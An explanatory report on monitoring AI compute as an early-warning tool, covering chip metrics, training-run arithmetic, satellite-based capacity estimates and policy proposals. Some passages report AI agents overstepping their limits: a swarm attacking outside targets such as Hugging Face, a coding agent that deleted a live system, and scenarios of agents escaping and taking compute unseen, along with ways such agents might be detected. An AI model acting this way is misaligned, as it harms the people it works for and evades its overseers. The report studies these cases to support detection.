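# Monitoring AI Compute Use as an Early-Warning Tool: What Would Be Measured and How Reliable It Is

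## Compute, data centres and what monitoring means

Compute monitoring means tracking where the computing power behind artificial intelligence is, how much of it is running, what it is running and for whom. Training an advanced AI system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and several researchers have argued that monitoring these chips could reveal a dangerous or sudden advance early. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that this would let governments respond faster. Parts of such a system exist. Research groups estimate the size of data centres from satellite images, and some laws require developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. No publicly known system combines all the parts and issues warnings.

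### Chips, buildings and tenants

"Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs AI. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known; Google makes the TPU, and Amazon makes Trainium. A newer chip may do the work of several older ones, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored with low precision) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing more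 than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses.

The chips sit in data centres. An ordinary server rack, a metal cabinet somewhat taller than a person, draws about 10 kilowatts. A current Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs draws over 100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers outside the building. Those chillers are visible in satellite images, which is one reason a very large site is hard to hide.

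Many AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider, which owns them or leases them from someone else, and send their jobs over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, mostly rent. Ownership figures can also overstate how much compute a developer has. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cannot use a large part of Google's chips, because Google rents them out or needs them for other things.

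An AI supercomputer's location does not reliably show who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% in China, but cautioned that people elsewhere can use many of these machines remotely.

### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

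Inference is the use of a finished model, as when someone asks a question and chips compute the answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but popular services produce billions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went to inference, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

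The difference between training and inference matters for early warning because a new capability usually first appears in training. A cluster that switches from serving customers to training a larger model is therefore more significant than a temporary rise in chatbot use. The two have become harder to tell apart, though. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that the stages after pretraining typically needed much less compute. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and much of it goes into running the model to produce the attempts it learns from. From outside, this part of training can look rather like inference.

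### Why watch compute rather than data or algorithms

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and because only a few suppliers make it. They rate compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any. They consider data and algorithms hard to detect. They also consider algorithms the hardest input to keep from others, and think data comes from too many places for anyone to monitor the supply. They give skilled people middling ratings except on quantifiability, where skilled people rank last.

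The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is easy to follow. Large clusters are detectable because of their size, their power draw and the permits they need. They are excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and because two users cannot use the same second of a chip's time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm and nobody can take it back. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Few firms make them. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Buyers now have more designs to choose from (Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips alongside Nvidia's), so a tally of Nvidia's sales alone would miss a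 good part of the total.

Excludability is mainly useful for control, because it lets a government or a cloud provider stop a job. Monitoring relies on the other three properties. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on its machines. This is the main gap in detectability, apart from the chance that someone hides a site underground or inside another industrial plant. To identify the models, the operator has to look at what its customers are doing and report it, which clearly reduces their privacy.

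### Capacity, usage and capability

Capacity is how much computing the installed chips could do at full speed. Usage is what the chips are actually doing, for whom, and at what fraction of full speed. Capability is what the resulting AI model can do. Satellite images and sales figures help estimate capacity, but they don't directly show usage or capability.

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is an example of the problem. It belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. In May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was taking all of the site's capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts, to run inference for Claude's subscribers. Anthropic's chief executive said the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing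 at a rate of 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk explaining that his own developers had already moved their training to a second site, Colossus 2.

A rival company moved into the data centre and the work there changed from training to inference, but the building, chips, power lines and chillers stayed the same, so a map of data centres would not have shown the change.

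*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives a less flattering account of why the chips were free. It relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If that is right, SpaceX could do less with the site than its capacity suggested, at least for training one very large model.

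The tenancy is also more complicated than the announcement suggested. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, put Anthropic's share at about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, roughly 100,000 more than Anthropic had given for Colossus 1. SpaceX was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2 at the time, so two competing developers shared that site. After the first three months, either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that it could take capacity back for its own projects. A correct record of who uses the GPUs may therefore be out of date a few months later.

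Developers also differ in how much of their chips' full speed they use. Palazzolo, in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, reported that xAI had around 500,000 GPUs but was getting only about 11% of their peak arithmetic performance, according to someone who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a competitor called that appallingly low, but said most rivals struggle to get past 40%. At 40%, a developer would need fewer than 140,000 of the same chips to do as much arithmetic as xAI, yet a ranking by capacity would put xAI far ahead.

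Compute is only an indirect measure of a model's capability. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model, became better than any human at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10^23 training operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Among general-purpose models, more compute has tended to bring more capability, though researchers disagree about how well compute predicts it.

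### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a computing job is measurable in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the formula that links the two:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. It falls below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

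Take a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The H100's peak 8-bit speed is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose that the developer achieves 35% utilisation and trains for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about the size of the run behind Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and listed in mid-2026 as the largest known. The cluster would be less than 1% of the world's stock at the start of that year. It would draw about 138 megawatts by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which is 700 watts for each H100, times 1.82 for the rest of the server, times 1.08 for cooling and other overheads.

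An outside observer may be able to determine the first two terms of the formula, at least approximately. The other two depend on how the cluster is used. At 11% utilisation, the same cluster over the same 90 days yields 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% it yields 7.7 × 10^26. Number format also affects the total. An H100 runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so a developer who trained in that format at 35% utilisation would get 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Overhead images would not show differences in utilisation or number format.

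A second method estimates training compute without using hardware data. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers) times the number of words or word-pieces in the training data. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. But developers of the largest models often don't disclose these details, and nobody can know the final count for a run that is still going, so a monitor who wants to give early warning has to rely mostly on hardware data.

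### From a picture to a warning

A dashboard, one of two kinds of display that recur in discussions of monitoring, plots indicators over time. Epoch AI's explorer of AI chip users, for example, charts the compute available to large American developers in H100-equivalents, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. Readers can see whose compute is growing and how fast. However, the explorer combines training and inference in one total and omits developers outside its chosen list. Its figures are also closer to capacity than the word "users" suggests, because they measure the chips available to a developer, whether or not they are busy. If a dashboard tracked actual activity instead, monthly averages would smooth out the bursts of training and the quiet spells when researchers study the results.

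A heat map shows intensity by place, or by actor, at one moment. Epoch AI also maps large data centres, and in its *Methodology* "compute" means the estimated capacity of the AI chips at a site. Such a map is useful for showing that compute is concentrated in a few regions and where new sites are being built. Colossus 1 would have looked the same on it before and after the change of tenant. Each point also combines everything at a location, so one unusual job among hundreds of ordinary ones would not show up.

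An early warning needs an indicator, a rule for when its value triggers an alarm, and someone who receives the alarm and can act on it, so neither display is an early warning by itself. In the example above, the indicator might be the running total of FLOP in a single job, the rule might be "notify when the total passes 10^26", and the recipient might be a regulator with the power to demand safety tests. The cluster would cross that threshold on the 17th day, leaving 73 days of training. This is the lead time, the gap between a warning and the event it warns of (here, the finished model). With a threshold of 10^25, the alarm would come after about 40 hours. If the operator reported only once a quarter, the notice could reach the regulator after the run was over, even if the threshold was well chosen.

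The rule can also produce false alarms and misses. If it were based on a site's electricity use instead, a chatbot doubling in popularity overnight would set off a false alarm, even though there was no new model. A specialised biological model on the scale of AlphaFold 2 would set off neither rule, which would be a miss if the model turned out to be dangerous.

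## Proposals for tracking compute and the events they would warn of

The designers of a warning system have to choose what event to detect, what data to use and whom to alert. The proposals published since 2021 differ widely on these choices, and several were never meant as warning systems.

### Who would watch, and with what data

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure AI development themselves, contracting out some of the work but keeping the main datasets and tools. Compute was a small part of a long list of things to measure, which also included bias in facial recognition and trends in research publishing. They saw a direct relationship between the compute used to develop a language model and its potential for benefit or harm. A government that knew where large amounts of compute were in use would therefore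 learn early which companies were likely to produce highly capable systems. This would give officials a list of companies to watch, but it would not alert them to a particular training run.

Whittlestone and Clark also proposed limiting officials to roughly what an ordinary customer sees, with no privileged access to company secrets, although security agencies might draw on classified material and confidential exchanges with industry. They suggested measuring compute by reading research papers and working out how much computation each result had taken. That only works if developers publish the details. The large AI laboratories now usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on a Chinese technology site.

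Sastry and colleagues described four ways of making AI development more visible through compute. Analysts could estimate developers' capabilities from public information about their compute, without anyone's cooperation. Governments could require cloud providers and AI developers to report the compute used in training. An international registry could record who holds each AI chip, though not what the chip is doing. Some form of workload monitoring could check the computing jobs themselves while protecting customers' privacy. The paper's 19 authors disagree considerably about which of these, if any, would be desirable. But they recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any scheme, and they accept that small but dangerous models would then need some other oversight.

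Haydn Belfield, one of the 19, proposed in 2025 that data centres file usage reports with national regulators. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor the national schemes. The reports would cover usage rather than capacity.

A proposal on an online forum is for a public map of high-risk data centres, with entries that anyone could check and correct. But such a map would not have shown the change of tenant at Colossus 1.

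The Open Compute Verification Observatory, proposed in 2026, would operate on public clusters. Researchers could presumably compare what they infer from their instruments with the jobs that actually ran, so the observatory may be a good place to test how accurate monitoring methods are. It is less likely to detect a frontier training run, because the leading developers train on private machines.

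The proposals that would collect usage data would generally show it to fewer people. Outsiders can check a satellite image, but they would have to trust a regulator's summary of confidential reports.

### "Pacing the frontier"

The question of what to measure became more urgent in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable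 swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

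Limiting the rate of AI progress requires a way to measure it. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that Amodei takes the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles as a model, but that satellites, which can count missiles, can't tell training from inference. The article adds that Amodei concedes companies might game limits on inputs.

Five days after the essay, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic says the compute figures are meant to relate what goes into a model to what the model can do, as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic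 used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the safety share was 12%. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, notes that the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so these safety shares are conservative.

These figures are also easy to misread. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives them as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources. That would be a larger amount, because a good part of Anthropic's compute serves customers. To publish comparable percentages, companies will have to agree on what total to use.

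In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why loss alone makes a poor limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model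 first. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident auditors. The checks IT之家 lists do not include a limit on training compute.

So far, most of the numbers come from the companies that the public would want to check. Whittlestone and Clark, who was then at Anthropic, predicted in 2021 that if governments did not build their own capacity, private interests would pay for measurement schemes suited to commercial ends. Outside evaluators now have access to companies, but they can't share everything they learn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,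 saying that it could help other developers go faster. The blogger thezvi welcomes the commitment to embedded evaluators but complains that companies, to protect their intellectual property, have stopped short of giving them the access an employee would have.

Outside monitoring of compute could help settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's slowdown. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving AI, and the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The blog accepts that something was probably delayed, since Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the public has only the company's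 word for when the run starts, and a compute monitor ought to be able to detect the start of a large training run.

### Four events and the data they need

An early-warning system might look for an undeclared training run, an unusually fast build-up of capacity, a developer moving its chips from serving customers to research, or an AI system acquiring compute without permission. Each event requires different data. The refresh rates below are based on how quickly each event can unfold.

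| Event | Quantity to watch | Unit | Refresh rate needed | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared large training run | Running total of operations in one job | FLOP | Daily | Data-centre job records, supported by telemetry (readings that chips report about themselves) |
| Fast build-up by one company or country | Installed capacity and its growth | H100-equivalents or megawatts | Monthly or quarterly | Satellite images, permits, chip sales and company accounts |
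| Shift from serving customers to training or automated research | Chip time given to each use | Chip-hours, and each use's share of them | Weekly | The developer's scheduling records, checked by embedded evaluators |
| AI system obtaining compute without permission | Chip time or model queries that no authorised person requested | Chip-hours, or queries per account | Hourly or faster | Cloud billing and access logs, network traffic |

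**An undeclared training run.** The cluster in the earlier example needed 17 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but one five times as large would need just over three. A weekly report could therefore arrive days after the larger cluster crossed the threshold. The monitor also needs a list of declared runs, because a large run is suspicious only if it isn't on the list.

Choosing a threshold looks harder than it did a year ago. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家, some of these models advanced the frontier, and some were well below the threshold. An alarm set at 10^26 FLOP would have missed all of these models. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation.

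Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold since June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial tests exempt small firms, but they would also exempt a secretive group with little revenue and a modest budget, a drawback if the aim is to catch undeclared runs. A lower threshold also means that much smaller clusters would need monitoring. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the example cluster, a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP in the same 17 days while drawing about 14 megawatts.

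backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of those plans assume that inspectors can watch every cluster big enough to matter. A reply to the comment points out that McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the most capable ones may well have used more. Even so, the models below the line are a problem for any system that watches only the very largest runs.

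**A fast build-up.** Satellite images and sales records are the best ways to detect this event, and Epoch AI's database already tracks much of what a monitor would need. It is harder to decide what counts as fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. At four times a year, spending doubles every six months and rises 41% in an ordinary quarter, so an alarm that went off whenever a leading developer doubled its compute would go off twice a year for Anthropic. The alarm would instead have to be set to detect departures from a steep trend.

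Contracts may give more notice than construction does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and puts its outstanding commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose such commitments, but a government building in secret does not, so monitoring a country-level build-up would still depend on imagery and chip sales.

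**A shift from customers to research.** If a developer believed that its latest model could speed up its own research, it might well give that model more chips, even if that left fewer for serving paying customers. Anthropic's accounts give a rare look at how a developer divides its compute. Tom's Hardware worked out that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%.

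The dollar amounts suggest a milder change than the shares do, though the change in shares looks like the kind a monitor would want to catch. Spending on serving customers more than doubled, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, while spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold. Anthropic could have done this by giving research most of its new chips, without taking any away from customers. A monitor should therefore track the amounts as well as the shares. It would also want to separate training from staff's everyday use of Claude, which the estimate combines.

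Anthropic also didn't file the figures until 26 October, almost four months after the half-year ended, and a six-month average can hide a change that lasted a few weeks. The company says it runs its compute as one pool shared by all its work and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Somebody would need access to the pool's records to produce a weekly figure, and embedded evaluators are the most likely candidates.

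### Compute obtained without permission

An AI system acting on its own might need very little hardware. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a server with eight H100s draws about 11 kilowatts, less than 0.004% of the power of a 300-megawatt site. No satellite image or electricity record would show that an agent had rented such a server. An agent might not need its own chips if it could send queries to a model running on someone else's.

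Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Signals in the Noise* how far open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect other traces of AI systems operating outside human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners from fields including cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety.

Bollinger and colleagues consider two scenarios. In the first, the only one that involves taking compute, an agent escapes from where it was running and acquires resources for itself. In the second, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. They think the second deserves more attention in the near term because it requires no new capabilities. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild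 the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A compute monitor would probably not have detected this, since the agent did not try to get more machines.

They list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility and for detection value. Only two rate high on both, and neither has to do with compute. One is the conversation logs that users share publicly when an AI system behaves manipulatively or refuses to comply. The other is output that is far too thorough or sophisticated for the task. The ratings for the traces closest to infrastructure and activity are less encouraging:

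| Trace in Bollinger and colleagues | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Statistical fingerprints of agents' infrastructure, such as preferred domains and cloud providers | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

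The paper calls traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable detection point available. A frontier-level agent needs a frontier-level model to do its reasoning, and only a few cloud providers run such models, so the agent's queries should pass through one of them.

It is less clear that outsiders could use traffic monitoring. The summary claims that none of the priority methods depends on help from AI companies or security services. But it also describes traffic monitoring as close to signals intelligence (the interception of communications) and acknowledges that cloud providers and sellers of model access are the ones who can see the traces. Public records of internet addresses and security certificates can reveal that a server exists, but not normally what queries it is sending. An agent using a stolen account would also look much like the account's owner. And the method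 fails if the agent runs on local machines, where, according to the paper, outsiders can see much less.

For these reasons, Bollinger and colleagues treat open-source work as a complement to confidential data. They say that open-source work alone could not detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They would like a federated international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and initially funded by philanthropy, with arrangements for infrastructure providers to share data.

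The paper acknowledges that its indicators were not tested on real cases, because no incident of loss of control had been confirmed. The ratings are judgements based on the literature and the interviews, not on measured rates of false alarms or misses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has collected hundreds of incidents from shared conversation logs, but the paper treats these as precursors to loss of control, such as deceptive behaviour, rather than as cases of it.

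A better test may now be possible, because METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, two months after the paper came out. Researchers could use the records to check which of the 12 traces were visible from outside, and how early.

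## Estimating computing capacity from satellite images, permits, chip sales and electricity records

Recognising an unusually fast build-up of computing power requires knowing roughly how much was there before. Epoch AI estimates computing capacity for its public database of AI data centres. It publishes its formulas and some of its mistakes, so others can check the method.

### From cooling equipment to chips

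Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or permit documents, then looks for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and found a large patch of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. A warehouse can look much the same from above, so the analysts check for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building and an electrical substation nearby.

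They then count and measure the cooling units, since nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. To count the fans they need images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends in a fairly regular way on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas convert the count into electrical power:

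IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for the heat that comes from power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the power the whole site can draw to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other companies, unless it has better evidence about a particular site.

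A third formula gives the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers, and IT overhead covers the other computing equipment around them. Together they come to about 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and Epoch AI applies the same figure to other makers' servers. The last step is to convert the chips to H100-equivalents.

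Take a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and chips that draw 1,200 watts each:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the performance of an Nvidia B200 at about 2.5 times that of an H100. If the site uses B200s, it would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier example cluster, which passed 10^26 FLOP on its 17th day, had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Built from B200s, it would need only about 84 MW of IT power.

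Satellite images don't show which type of chip a data center uses, so the type is often a guess. Epoch AI infers it from the company that owns the hardware and the chips that company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can change the capacity estimate more than miscounting the cooling fans would. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 100 MW would support about 48,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what the same power would support with B200s.

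Even among American sites, the ranking depends on whether power or compute is measured. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has more IT power than OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but Epoch AI estimates that it has less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000). Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the chips in Abilene.

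### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI has been able to compare its estimate of a site's cooling capacity with the true figure in two cases, and it calls both estimates near-perfect. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building specified a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

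For other sites, the analysts could compare the model's outputs only with indirect figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The outputs were between 77% and 118% of these reference values. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI initially found larger errors and then adjusted the model using the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the model's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW site, that would mean a range of about 71 to 140 MW, or 34,000 to 67,000 chips.

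Product specifications allow for even larger errors, up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can run at different settings. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice when it has identified the equipment correctly. Misidentifying the equipment can make the estimate far too high. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts (GW). They caught the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error, such as an estimate of 150 megawatts (MW) for a 100 MW site.

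Comparing several sources helps check an estimate. Epoch AI had six figures for the total facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the figures came from Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models, so the six are not independent measurements, but the highest is only 37% above the lowest.

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, also counted chillers. It found 119 at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse there. It put their capacity at roughly 200 MW and judged this enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips. With Epoch AI's overheads, 200 MW of IT power would run about 96,000, so chip estimates based on the same chiller count could differ by 15%.

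An estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 can still expose a large exaggeration. Tom's Hardware reported that images of Colossus 2 showed only 350 MW of cooling capacity, despite claims that the site had reached 1 GW. Even if the true cooling capacity were 1.4 times higher, it would be only 490 MW.

### Half the world's compute

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers covered 13 large American sites when it launched in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Together they had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world's total. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

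Epoch AI's database now has 99 sites. The 13 added since September raised its coverage by only about two percentage points, presumably because so many new chips went into other buildings over the same period. Epoch AI therefore has to keep finding sites to maintain its coverage.

The missing half differs systematically from the half that is covered. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW may be absent and could together hold a significant amount of compute. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States. Its cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, because they have no obvious fans outside. Some local governments don't put permits online. The B200 version of the example cluster, at 84 MW of IT power, is about the size at which coverage becomes incomplete. A developer could therefore run a job well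 above 10^26 FLOP at a site that is not in the database.

Coverage is much better for the largest sites, and their growth is easy to follow. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, which launched that month, held the record in early September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has about 1,475,000, very close to what the trend would give after 27 months. The record for IT power has doubled only every ten months, as Epoch AI reported in September, because newer chips do more computing per watt. At these rates, power grows about 2.3 times a year and compute about 3.3 times, so tracking megawatts alone would understate the growth in compute.

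The data behind such trends need checking. The table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of compute records lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 from August 2024, 21 months before the company took over the site. Another entry, labelled as a test of cooling quantities, repeats the figures for Google's Omaha data centre, so adding up the whole table would count Omaha twice.

Forecasts are a harder test than estimates of existing capacity, and some from the launch can now be checked. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which was very nearly right. The forecast dates were too early. Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW of total facility power in February, but in April it had only about 560,000 H100-equivalents, too few to need that much power. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was expected to pass 1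 GW in May, but its current 676 MW of IT power implies a total of about 950 MW, even with the higher standard PUE of 1.4.

### Watching construction and watching operation

Companies' own announcements can be much less reliable than satellite images, but one about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, was accurate. Khazna, the company building it, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on the 100 MW site. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, compares the announcement with a free satellite image from the day before, which shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter.

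On 21 April 2025, Khazna said in a press release that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and in August the eastern end still had no steel. FAS acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The April release said the first phase would be completed in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

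The second case study is Colossus 1, where, according to FAS, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. Photographs taken in spring 2025 from an aeroplane, on a flight arranged for the purpose, showed 35 turbines. FAS thinks a satellite could also have shown them. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July it received permission for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

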